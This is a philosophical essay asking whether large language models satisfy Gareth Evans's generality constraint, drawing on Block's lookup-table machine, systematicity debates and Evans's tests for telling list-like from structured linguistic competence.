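# Recombining Words and Recombining Concepts: What Language Models Show about the Generality Constraint

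## The generality constraint and what goes on inside a language model

The generality constraint is a principle in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to have a thought. Gareth Evans formulated it in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Roughly, if someone can think that Anna is tall, and also has the concept of being hungry and some way of thinking about Boris, they must be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Boris is tall. If they could never think these things, then on Evans's view they would not be thinking that Anna is tall either.

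Philosophers have applied the principle to people, animals and perception. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer and more difficult case. A language model can produce "Anna is hungry" and "Boris is tall" as easily as "Anna is tall", and the same goes for practically any other names and predicates. But Evans was writing about thoughts, not sentences, and this ability doesn't settle whether anything inside the model recombines when the words do.

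### Evans's principle

Evans wrote that anyone who can think that a is F "must have the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", for any other property G the person has a conception of (quoted in Lievers, *The Structure of Thoughts*). Read literally, this varies only the property. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that Evans varies the object too, in a footnote. He places the thought that a is F at the intersection of two series of thoughts, one that changes the object (a is F, b is F, c is F) and one that changes the property (a is F, a is G, a is H).

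Evans held that to entertain a thought is to know what it would be for the thought to be true, without having to believe it. In the passage that Lievers cites, this knowledge comes from two separate pieces of knowledge, an idea of an object and an idea of a property. If they really are separate, each can be combined with other ideas, which is why the parts of thoughts can be recombined. Evans thought of these ideas as abilities, not inner symbols, so his principle does not presuppose a sentence-like code in the head. It also leaves open what the parts of a thought consist of, which makes it easier to apply to a computer program.

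Christopher Peacocke later gave a different justification. On his account, to possess a concept is to know what it is for something to be the concept's semantic value, meaning the object or property that the concept stands for. If a thinker can think Fa, she knows what it is for something to be the semantic value of F, and she grasps what joining F to a name-like concept amounts to. If she also has the concept b, she knows what it is for something to be the semantic value of b. She therefore knows what it would be for Fb to be true, so she can entertain Fb. The derivation depends on F contributing the same thing to both thoughts. Peacocke builds this into possessing the concept, but with a language model one would have to find out whether it is true.

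Evans's defence of the generality constraint requires more of a thinker than Peacocke's does. For Evans, a thinker must ultimately have an idea of what distinguishes the object they are thinking about from every other object. Peacocke objected that this relies on a questionable theory of identity. Lievers finds Peacocke's alternative too abstract, because it makes the link between basic thoughts and perception an afterthought.

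### Three choices in any version

Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans's generality constraint is more a template than a single principle, and that anyone who uses it has to decide what counts as an ability, what counts as entertaining a thought, and which substitutions the thinker must be able to make.

To say that someone can entertain a thought is to say that she would entertain it under certain conditions. Views differ on how far those conditions may depart from the actual ones. A generous view follows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, on which a speaker's knowledge of her language covers even sentences she could never finish because of limits on her memory or attention. A stricter view, which Clapp and Duhau find in Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), requires that the creature can think the thought independently of any particular stimulus.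 For a language model, being "able" to do something might mean doing it when given one particular prompt, over a wide range of prompts, or only after further training.

Entertaining a thought is harder to define. It could require grasping what would make the thought true, having a way of checking it, or only recognising that it is the kind of thing that could be true. Evans chose the first, a requirement so demanding that ordinary people may not meet it. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from John Searle, comparing "Obama passed the health care bill" with "The health care bill passed Obama". Any speaker can see that the second sentence is grammatical, but without context it brings no particular state of affairs to mind. If people had to grasp truth conditions for the second sentence in order to entertain the first thought, most would fail.

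Everyone agrees that substitutions must be grammatical, so nobody has to be able to think "a b is". Evans added in a footnote that the predicate must also suit the subject's category. The stock example of a mismatch is "Caesar is prime", which is grammatical but commits what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, because Caesar was a man and only numbers are prime. Under Evans's restriction, someone who can think that two is prime and that Caesar was Roman need not be able to think that Caesar is prime.

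Elisabeth Camp rejects the restriction. She argues that absurd sentences often support real inferences. For example, if Caesar is a prime number, then Caesar is a number and has exactly two divisors. Hearers rely on such inferences when they interpret a metaphor like Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". Camp sees no good reason to deny truth conditions to a sentence that has an inferential role. Other philosophers still hold that such sentences are nonsense.

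Peter Carruthers uses the honeybee to argue for weakening the constraint in a different place. A bee can perhaps represent that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it. But it may be unable to represent that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber, because it navigates by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell inside. If so, the bee has no concepts at all under a strong constraint, which covers every concept the creature could possess. Carruthers prefers a weak constraint that requires only some recombination. Carruthers (2012) concludes in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the case for invertebrate concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011) replies in *Do honeybees have concepts?* that honeybees do not meet the constraint.

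Clapp and Duhau doubt that the bee violates even the strong version. If it has two separate systems of representation, each with its own grammar, then the hybrid thought is not well formed in either, and lacking it does not violate the constraint. This is a fair point about bees, but it lets a defender of the constraint explain away any failure of two contents to combine by positing a second system. The same defence would be available for a language model, so a failure to combine two contents is only weak evidence of a violation unless there is some independent reason to think that they belong to one system.

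Imogen Dickie also defends a weaker constraint, offering a new argument for it and objecting to two arguments for Evans's strong version. Evans himself conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

Strict versions of all three choices would set a standard that probably no human being meets, while lenient ones would make the constraint trivial. The second choice matters most for language models. They pass if entertaining a thought is only handling grammatical sentences, but if it is knowing what would make the sentence true, whether they pass is almost entirely open. The dispute over Caesar matters less in practice, because an experimenter can stay with combinations such as "Boris is tall" that Evans and Camp both require. And if the constraint is an ideal even for people, a few failed combinations would not by themselves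 disqualify a model.

### Concepts, perception and systematicity

Much of the interest in the constraint comes from its use in drawing boundaries. *Invertebrate Minds* describes a view on which having a mind means having concepts that obey it. More commonly, philosophers use it to separate conceptual states, such as beliefs, from nonconceptual ones, such as visual experiences. Lievers lists other reasons for separating the two, among them that experience is finer-grained than our stock of concepts, that a perception can persist despite conclusive evidence against it, and that we share perceptual content with animals and children.

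Richard Heck also argued from generality that belief and perception have different kinds of content. Someone who can believe that a is F and that b is G can typically also believe that a is G and that b is F, but vision may not allow such recombination. Suppose, as Heck does, that the visual system can explicitly represent two points as having the same colour only if they lie on one small connected surface. Then vision can represent "x is the same colour as y" for some pairs of points but not others, and the constraint fails. Duhau (2009) criticises this argument in *Conceptuality and Generality*, and Clapp and Duhau make the related objection that subject and predicate are notions from the grammar of thought. If vision has a different format, it makes little sense to ask whether subjects and predicates can trade places in it, and a negative answer would reflect its format rather than its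 content. The same caution applies to language models, which work internally with lists of numbers. We need an account of what counts as a part before we can ask whether the parts recombine.

The constraint is closely related to what cognitive scientists call systematicity. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defined the systematicity of language as the fact that the ability to produce or understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to produce or understand certain others. Whoever understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". By contrast, a tourist who has learned a sentence about Granny's cat and Uncle Arthur's mat from a phrase book may have no idea how to say that the cat is Uncle Arthur's. Evans drew a similar contrast with an invented language of a hundred sentences, which a speaker might master as whole sentences or word by word.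 Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic too.

For Evans, generality is a condition on what counts as thought. Fodor instead treats systematicity as an observed fact about minds that needs explaining. He explains it by saying that thoughts have constituents that keep their content from one thought to the next. He and Pylyshyn used this argument against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Today's language models descend from that programme.

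Clapp and Duhau find a gap in the argument. The examples from language require only that a speaker recognise the rearranged sentence as grammatical, and that standard is empty when applied to thought. If a creature's inner "sentences" form a mere list and none of them has parts, then none can be rearranged, so the creature never fails to recognise a rearrangement and counts as systematic. A test is evidence of structure only if it identifies the parts independently of the creature's ability to handle its own representations.

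### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough for researchers to examine its inner workings easily. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has its own vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2. Training sets these numbers, along with the rest of the model's adjustable numbers, called weights.

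Suppose the input is "Anna is tall", and count each word as one token. The model looks up the vector for each token, adds information about its position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve and the largest recent models have many more. Each layer does two things. In the first step, attention, it computes for every token a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that themselves depend on the vectors. In the second, a small network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to what came in:

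h′ = h + A + M

Here h is a token's vector as it enters the layer, A is what attention adds, M is what the small network computes from h + A, and h′ is the vector passed to the next layer. The vectors the layers compute are the model's hidden states. A model with twelve layers computes thirty-six hidden states for three tokens.

In models of this family, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at "Anna" therefore contain nothing about her being tall, because "tall" comes later, but those at "tall" can contain information about Anna. If any single hidden state stands for the whole thought, it has to be at the last word or later.

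The model uses the final hidden state of the last token to compute a score s_w for every token w in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities, so that the probability of w is exp(s_w) divided by the sum of exp(s_v) over all tokens v. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and carry out instructions. The basic procedure is defined without reference to objects, properties or thoughts. If something in the model functions as a concept, it is there because it helped with prediction or with the later training.

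A representation could be in a model's weights or in its hidden states. The weights stay fixed while the model runs and correspond loosely to standing knowledge. The hidden states change with the input, so they are the better place to look for a thought that the model is having at the moment, if it has any. The representation might be an entire hidden state, a particular weighted combination of its numbers, or a pattern spread over several tokens. A further technical problem is how one vector could carry both Anna and tallness in a form that lets later layers use them separately. Correlation is also not enough. If some pattern of numbers accompanies every mention of Anna but nothing later in the computation depends on it, there is little reason to say that it represents her for the model.

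A language model automatically reuses the same vector for "Anna" in every sentence that contains the name, but this shows only that its input has reusable parts, as printed text does. After a few layers, the hidden state at "Anna" also carries information from the preceding words, so it differs from one sentence to another. It is an empirical question whether some component of that state stays the same across sentences and keeps doing the same job.

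### Recombining words and recombining representations

The word "recombination" can mean two things. String recombination is producing text that combines words in new, grammatical ways. Representational recombination occurs when the same internal component is part of different thoughts and makes the same contribution to each.

Evans would have insisted on a separation like this. Grush (2018) explains in *Understanding Evans* that Evans carefully kept claims about language apart from claims about thought, and allowed that a speaker can use a proper name to refer to its bearer without being able to think about the bearer. Sainsbury (2025) likewise writes in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that, for Evans, acquiring a name is easy but thinking about the individual it names is intellectually demanding.

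A language model that has just processed "Anna lent Boris a bicycle" may produce "Boris lent Anna a bicycle" when asked to reverse the roles. The text shows that the words have been recombined, but at least two internal arrangements could produce it. In one, the hidden states for both sentences include the same component for Anna, joined to the role of lender in the first sentence and borrower in the second. The model's answers about who has the bicycle and who should return it depend on that component in both cases. In the other arrangement, each sentence produces its own state, the two states share no part that affects what comes next, and training has linked each state to suitable continuations. The printed sentences could be identical, but part of one thought recurs in the other only under the first arrangement.

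## Why writing every combination of words does not satisfy the constraint

Even if a model went beyond the two bicycle sentences and wrote every grammatical combination of a long list of names and predicates, that would not show that it meets the generality constraint.

1. The generality constraint concerns the thoughts that a subject can entertain.
2. A system can produce a sentence without entertaining the thought that the sentence expresses.
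3. A system can do this for a whole set of sentences, producing all of them and entertaining none of the thoughts.
4. So the fact that a system produces all the sentences does not show that it meets the constraint.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. Any single ticket in a raffle can lose, but they can't all lose. In the same way, it might have turned out that a speaker could parrot any one sentence, while nobody could produce the complete set without understanding it. A very short program rules this out:

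```
names = ["Anna", "Boris", "Clara", "David", "Elena",
         "Felix", "Greta", "Hugo", "Irina", "Jonas"]
predicates = ["tall", "hungry", "asleep", "angry", "Roman",
              "famous", "late", "married", "bald", "rich"]
for name in names:
    for predicate in predicates:
        print(name, "is", predicate)
```

The program prints 100 sentences by combining ten names with ten predicates, and an eleventh predicate would add ten more. Nobody would say it has thoughts about Anna. If we replaced "tall" with "glorp", it would run exactly as before. If we added "single" to the predicates, it would print both that Anna is married and that Anna is single, because it has no way to detect the contradiction.

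The program reuses its parts, putting one stored string, "Anna", into ten different sentences. But the string contributes only four letters to each sentence, so this is still only string recombination. Shared parts are not enough unless what they contribute depends on what they stand for.

The argument's conclusion is only about evidence. A system that really entertained the hundred thoughts could print the same hundred lines, so the argument doesn't settle whether any language model meets the constraint. The program does meet it in a trivial sense. Under the constraint, a subject that can think that a is F must also be able to think certain other thoughts, so something that can't think anything, such as the program or a stone, never violates it. The interesting question is whether a language model has thoughts and, if so, whether they recombine.

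People can also produce a sentence without entertaining the thought it expresses. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), imagine someone who knows no French but says French sentences aloud phonetically. With ten French names and ten French predicates on cards, she could recite all hundred combinations. She can probably think all of those thoughts in English, so she may well meet the constraint, but the recital is no evidence that she does.

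With a small change to its grammar, the program could also print "I am tall", "I am hungry" and "I am F" for any other F. Printing these sentences would not give it the special connection to certain sources of information that, for Evans, a first-person thought has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* compares this connection with the one for "here". Information from perceiving one's immediate surroundings tends to control "here"-thoughts, while information from introspection and other channels tends to control "I"-thoughts. Someone with a headache is disposed to think "I have a headache" without first having to identify the person whose head hurts.

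A language model will write "I am hungry" when it continues a shipwrecked sailor's diary, and "I don't get hungry" when it answers a user's question. We can't tell from either sentence whether information about the model's own condition influenced the words. The second might come entirely from text about chatbots and something that identifies the model as a chatbot. Evans would call a judgement reached this way identification-dependent, because it rests on two other judgements, that b is F and that a is b. A model could write "I am F" for every F in the dictionary without having anything comparable to introspection, and whether it does have anything comparable is an empirical question.

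### Block's machine

Unlike the printing program, a machine that Ned Block (1981) described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* can answer a question about Anna. Block starts with all the strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour or less, which are finite in number because English has finitely many typable words. He then imagines a large team of programmers who pick out every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

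The machine stores these conversations on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, selects one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for an hour, whatever the interrogator says.

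If the interrogator types "Anna lent Boris a bicycle. Who has it?", the machine finds a conversation that begins this way and types "Boris". If the interrogator swaps the names, it finds another conversation and types "Anna". Both answers are correct, but they come from separate entries, and someone could erase one without affecting the other. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies was the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism.

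The obvious reply is that the machine is too big to exist. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ strings of twenty tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, so it is fairer to use the psychologist George Miller's estimate, cited by Block, of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so there are still about 6 × 10¹⁶ such sentences for every bit in the model.

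Training couldn't fill such a table either. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), report that Google trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens. A text of that length contains at most 3.6 × 10¹² twenty-token strings, because at most one starts at each token. Nearly all the twenty-token sentences that such a model could be asked to handle are missing from its training text.

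Block anticipated the point about size and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input, and he was right that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. For the same reason, his machine supports premise 3 for whole conversations as well as isolated sentences. But it gives us no reason to think that an actual language model works like this, and the numbers above are a very good reason to think that none does.

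### What the size of the table leaves open

Language models store some text word for word. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an article on copyright, reports a study that extracted 2,934,762 different fifty-token sequences of training text from a 65-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama. It also cites estimates that verbatim memorisation takes up 0.1% of the weights in some models and 10% in others. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the storage capacity of models in bits, and its predictions of how much they memorise are off by 1.7% on average. Storage in a real model is therefore limited and to some extent measurable, so a model could look up some of its sentences but not all of them.

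The size argument is also much weaker for sentences of the form "a is F", which matter most here. Ten thousand names and ten thousand predicates make only 100 million such sentences. At ten tokens per sentence and 16 bits per token, the full list takes up 2 gigabytes, which would fit easily in the 2 terabytes taken up by a trillion 16-bit weights. The training text gives a better reason to doubt that models have such a list, because it is unlikely to contain anything close to every pairing, and it is hard to see where else the entries would come from.

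Even for long sentences, ruling out a lookup table does not show that a system recombines concepts. A system that handles far more sentences than it stores must reuse something, but that could be a sentence frame, a pair of adjacent words or a rule of thumb.

In the simplest case, a program might contain the template "X lent Y a Z" and an instruction to answer "Y" when asked who has the Z. That single template would let it handle millions of sentences correctly, and it would work equally well with nonsense words in the slots. Block suggested that a smaller machine could imitate ordinary, inattentive human conversation by combining a few stored conversation trees with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot.

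Local statistics can also produce new sentences. A bigram model, an early kind of statistical language model, chooses each word on the basis of the one before it. Suppose that in some body of text "is" follows "Boris" half the time, and "tall" follows "is" once in 200 times. Then the model continues "Boris" with "is tall" with probability

P(is | Boris) × P(tall | is) = 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025

even if "Boris is tall" never occurs in the text. The second factor would be the same for Anna or the Eiffel Tower, because the calculation ignores everything before "is". With 50,000 words the model needs a table of 2.5 billion word pairs, and from that table it can compute a probability for any of the 10⁹⁴ strings. Attention makes today's models very different, since each token can draw on everything that precedes it. But the example shows that a small system can write a vast number of new combinations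 without connecting the subject to the predicate.

A large collection of special-purpose rules is harder to rule out than a look-up table. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, to argue that language models aren't always look-up tables. A table returns only what has been stored in it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give you 13 × 12. But when researchers retrained the model on data that lacked a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal in tests that included the missing part, which a stored list of games can't explain. However, Goldstein and Levinstein point to later work suggesting that the model gets from the board position to a move by thousands of one-shot rules, not a few general principles. So a system can pass a test that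 no table could pass and still rely on many special-purpose rules.

Yetman takes the failure of the table as support for the view that representations drive some of what language models do. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. These conditions are substantial, but they don't require recombination, because a model could have one state for Anna's being tall and a completely different one for Boris's being tall, and both could meet all four.

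Millière and Buckner treat Block's machine as the null hypothesis about language models, a deflationary explanation to accept until the evidence rules it out. They think it does, because models can blend patterns from their training data into new text. That seems right, but a model that isn't a lookup table could still be producing its text from templates, statistics, rules or some combination of them.

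### Judging by what people say

When a child says that Anna is hungry and later that the dog is hungry, we accept that she has the concept of hunger without inspecting her brain. It may therefore seem unfair to ask for evidence about hidden states from a machine that speaks better than she does. Block considered a similar objection, that we normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs, and that anyone who also looks at the mechanism has changed the meaning of "intelligence".

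He answered with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. We think Jones is a genius until we find out that he is playing each grandmaster's moves against the other. The games were misleading evidence of his ability. We make similar judgements about people in ordinary cases. Millière and Buckner mention a student who finds the answer key to a test online and copies it out. We don't credit her with understanding the subject, even if every answer is right.

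The child's words are good evidence because children can't memorise millions of sentences, and a child who says she is hungry usually reaches for food as well. By contrast, Millière and Buckner cite research in which neural networks gave the right answers to millions of examples that had been labelled at random, so there was no principle to learn. We can therefore treat the same sentence as strong evidence from a child and weak evidence from a language model without applying a double standard.

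This makes the model's sentences weaker evidence that it has concepts, but not evidence that it lacks them. It also doesn't mean that a model has to work the way a brain does. Block claimed that certain ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, but he thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians are intelligent merely because they process information differently from us.

### If the constraint only concerns abilities

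Evans thought of ideas as abilities, and Dickie likewise states the constraint in terms of capacities. We usually tell what people can do by watching them do it. If a woman can ride every bicycle in the shop, no question remains about whether she has the right internal structure for cycling. One might say the same about a model that does all the right things with "Boris is hungry".

Interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, turns this into a theory of the mind. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is sufficiently complex and best explained by beliefs and desires. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Whether it has a particular kind of internal state is not directly relevant. An interpretationist could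 say that a model meets the constraint if its behaviour is best explained by its having the recombined thoughts.

The appeal to abilities does not work on its own. Clapp and Duhau would have us specify conditions for the ability, but whatever the conditions, it is still an ability to entertain a thought. Watching the woman ride a bicycle settles whether she can, because we can see riding. We cannot see a thought, only the sentence, and according to premise 2 a system can produce the sentence without the thought.

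Interpretationism does better, because it explains what having the thought amounts to. But it requires the system to act in ways that promote goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for this mixed and conclude that the question is open. Models adapt their strategies in economic games, and coding agents break a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. However, the user sets the agent's goals, each session typically starts from a blank slate, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change the behaviour. So an interpretationist can accept the numbered argument as it stands, since a list of sentences is far less behaviour than her view requires.

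The disagreement is about whether a system's inner workings still matter once all its behaviour has been taken into account. Block's machine is meant to show that they do. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, disqualifies it. If that is correct, the machine does not combine the right behaviour with the wrong inner workings, so it is not a counterexample to interpretationism.

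A critic could instead amend the definition to require that an intelligent system respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that the critic would then be conceding his point, because the amendment puts a condition on internal processing. He added that human thinking might only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, in which case a strict version of the condition would disqualify humans too.

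Evans would not have accepted the purely behavioural reading, because he required a common cause behind the way a speaker handles sentences that share a word. An interpretationist can drop that requirement, but she is then defending a different constraint. Studies of hidden states would matter to her mainly as explanations of how a model produces its behaviour.

### Using the sentences in context

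A chatbot can also use sentences to draw inferences and make suggestions. If a user writes that Boris is tall and the doorway is low, the chatbot may suggest that he duck. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that language models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions. Camp's defence of "Caesar is prime" gives some support to a similar conclusion. If a sentence's role in inference is a reason to give it truth conditions, then a model that draws the right inferences from "Boris is tall" seems to grasp more than the sentence's grammar.

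This is a good objection to any comparison between a chatbot and the printing program. Drawing the right consequences is evidence of something beyond recombining strings, but the strength of that evidence depends on how else the model could have arrived at them. The words "tall" and "duck" often occur near "doorway", so the model might have produced the advice about Boris from word associations alone.

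We can make the test harder by telling the model that Anna is short and Boris is tall, and asking which of them should duck. A link between "tall" and "duck" isn't enough to pick out a person. The rule "choose the last name before the word *tall*" correctly picks Boris here, but it wrongly picks Anna in "Boris, unlike Anna, is tall". Each new test rules out some of the simpler explanations. If a model keeps passing, we have much better evidence that it has structured representations than if it only writes the sentences.

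Yetman argues that no behaviour reliably shows what is going on inside the system that produces it. In his example, Maha is driving home from work along a memorised route when her partner calls and asks her to pick up their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she comes home with the children, the natural explanation is that she used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she could also have tried every possible road or followed a rule, such as "take every second right turn", that she knew would get her there. If she comes home alone, she may still have had a good map and found every road closed.

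### Behavioural and representational systematicity

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to experiments on neural networks. A model is behaviourally systematic if it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly. It is representationally systematic if its internal representations have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such performance required. Vegner and colleagues say that most benchmarks test behavioural systematicity, although their creators often present the results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about representations.

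A behavioural test is useful only to the extent that passing it depends on the ability it is meant to measure. Vegner and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on animals. The animal sees two red shapes and has to choose between a pair of blue shapes and a pair with one red and one blue. Choosing the blue pair appears to show that the animal grasps sameness, but some animals turned out to be responding to the entropy of the display, a measure of its variety. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the kinds of item in a set, where p is the proportion of items of each kind. Two items of the same kind have an entropy of 0 bits and two of different kinds have 1 bit, so an animal can match low variety with low variety without comparing the items as same or different.

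In one of the three situations that Vegner and colleagues distinguish, a model behaves systematically on a test that doesn't require systematicity, so neither success nor failure on the test is evidence about the model's representations. They give the example of SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. Other researchers have argued that a network can do well on SCAN with simple modelling tricks and no structured representations. Asking a model to write out "a is F" for every name and predicate is another such test, because the printing program gets a perfect score.

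In another, the model behaves systematically on a test that requires it. Anyone who agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn will count this as evidence of systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues think proof would still require examining the model's internal workings. They add that a model that behaved systematically without such representations would be a theoretical breakthrough, because it would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to explain systematic behaviour without structured representations. How strongly a good behavioural result supports the presence of systematic representations therefore depends partly on whether Fodor and Pylyshyn's disputed theory is right.

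The remaining case is a model that fails a valid test. The model may still have structured representations, so inferring that it lacks them would be the same error in the opposite direction. Developmental psychologists face this problem with young children, who may fail a task because they are distracted or not interested. Vegner and colleagues describe how a network could fail despite having such representations. One component might have representations that support systematic behaviour, while another component, between it and the output, does not preserve the structure.

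A model can also fail because of how the tokeniser splits its input. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 receives "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which largely explains why such models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. If a model gets a sum wrong for this reason, the mistake is little evidence of how it represents quantities. Similarly, a model might handle "Anna is tall" but fail when the name is a rare one that the tokeniser splits into fragments, and still have a recombinable representation of being tall.

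## Telling a list of sentences from a structured competence

Evans also worked on a narrower version of this problem in his posthumous paper *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), which is about how people understand a language rather than which thoughts they can have. He considered speakers who respond in the same way to every sentence of a language but may do so for different reasons, and described evidence that would distinguish them.

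His language has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. a stands for John and b for Harry, while F means bald and G means happy, so "a is F" means that John is bald.

### Three theories of the same language

A theory of meaning, in Evans's sense, is a set of axioms from which one can derive the conditions under which each sentence is true. At least three such theories fit this language.

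The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom is that "a is F" is true if and only if John is bald. Nothing in the theory connects it to the axiom that "b is F" is true if and only if Harry is bald.

The rule theory has 21 axioms. Ten specify what each name stands for, and ten specify what a thing must be like to satisfy each predicate. The last is a rule of combination: a sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the thing the name stands for satisfies the predicate. The truth condition of "a is F" follows from the axiom for a, the axiom for F and the rule of combination.

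The folded theory has only 20 axioms because it keeps the name axioms unchanged and builds the rule into the predicate axioms. Its axiom for F is that, for any name, the sentence joining that name to F is true if and only if the thing the name stands for is bald.

All three theories entail the same 100 truth conditions, so a speaker's verdicts on the sentences can't be evidence for one theory over the others. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated the same difficulty for grammar with a story quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*. Boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and boys at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

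In Quine's story, we know which rules guide a boy because we know which school he went to. Evans needed a way to tell which rules guide speakers who have never seen any of the theories written down. He proposed that a theory of meaning describes a speaker's dispositions, and that a disposition in the full sense is an underlying state that causes a pattern of behaviour, not merely the pattern. According to the definition in Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986), a speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if she has this disposition: whenever she hears *a* joined to a predicate she understands, she judges the sentence true if and only if John has the property in question. Tacit knowledge of what *F* means is a matching disposition that covers every name she understands. This resembles the generality constraint but applies to understanding sentences.

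On the list theory, a speaker has 100 underlying states, and on the rule theory, as Evans interpreted it, she has 20. If her competence is structured, two states help explain her response to any one sentence, and each state helps explain her responses to ten. Two speakers can therefore agree about all 100 sentences and still differ in their underlying states, and this difference doesn't depend on how we describe them.

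### Learning, loss and revision

Evans thought that a complete neurophysiological account would decide between the theories, but that we could get strong evidence earlier from how speakers acquire and lose sentences. Martin Davies later added evidence from how speakers revise sentences. The numbers below follow from the 10 by 10 grid.

| | List theory | Rule theory | Folded theory |
|---|---|---|---|
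| Axioms | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| Sentences that come free after learning the 19 that contain a or F | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| Sentences lost when one word's state fails | no word states; sentences go singly | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences changed by one correction to a word | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences changed by one correction to the way words combine | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Suppose a learner is taught the meanings of all ten sentences containing the name a and all ten containing the predicate F. "a is F" belongs to both groups, so she has learned 19 sentences. If her competence is list-like, she needs separate instruction on each of the other 81. If it is structured, she can work them out, because she has met every word and can compare the names across the sentences containing F and the predicates across the sentences containing a. With n names and m predicates, she would need to learn n + m − 1 sentences and could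 work out the other (n − 1)(m − 1). A learner who could already tell which part of a sentence meant what would need only ten sentences, such as "a is F", "b is G" and so on, each pairing a new name with a new predicate, and could work out the other 90. If someone then introduced an eleventh name, she could learn one sentence containing it and work out nine more.

How someone learns a language is not conclusive evidence about the competence she ends up with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares knowledge that a person needs only while learning a language to the training wheels on a bicycle. Someone could work out what the words mean, use this to understand all 100 sentences, store each sentence separately and then forget what the words mean. She would pass the learning test even though her final competence was a list of sentences.

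The pattern in which a speaker loses sentences is evidence about her finished competence. A list-like speaker can forget "a is F" and keep the other 99 sentences. A structured speaker who loses the state for a loses all ten sentences containing it, and if she also loses the state for F, she loses 19 in total, because "a is F" contains both words. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to remove ten sentences from the grid, and only 20 of them remove a complete row or column. If a list-like speaker lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would make up a complete row or column is therefore about one in 870 billion. Real losses would be messier, but if the separate entries fail independently, even a rough tendency for sentences with a shared word to disappear together would be hard to explain on the list theory.

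To test revision, suppose a speaker has always taken F to mean bald, and someone tells her that "a is F" means that John is grey-haired. A list-like speaker changes her understanding of that sentence only, and still takes "b is F" to mean that Harry is bald. A structured speaker who traces the mistake to F changes her understanding of all ten sentences containing F, including the nine that nobody mentioned.

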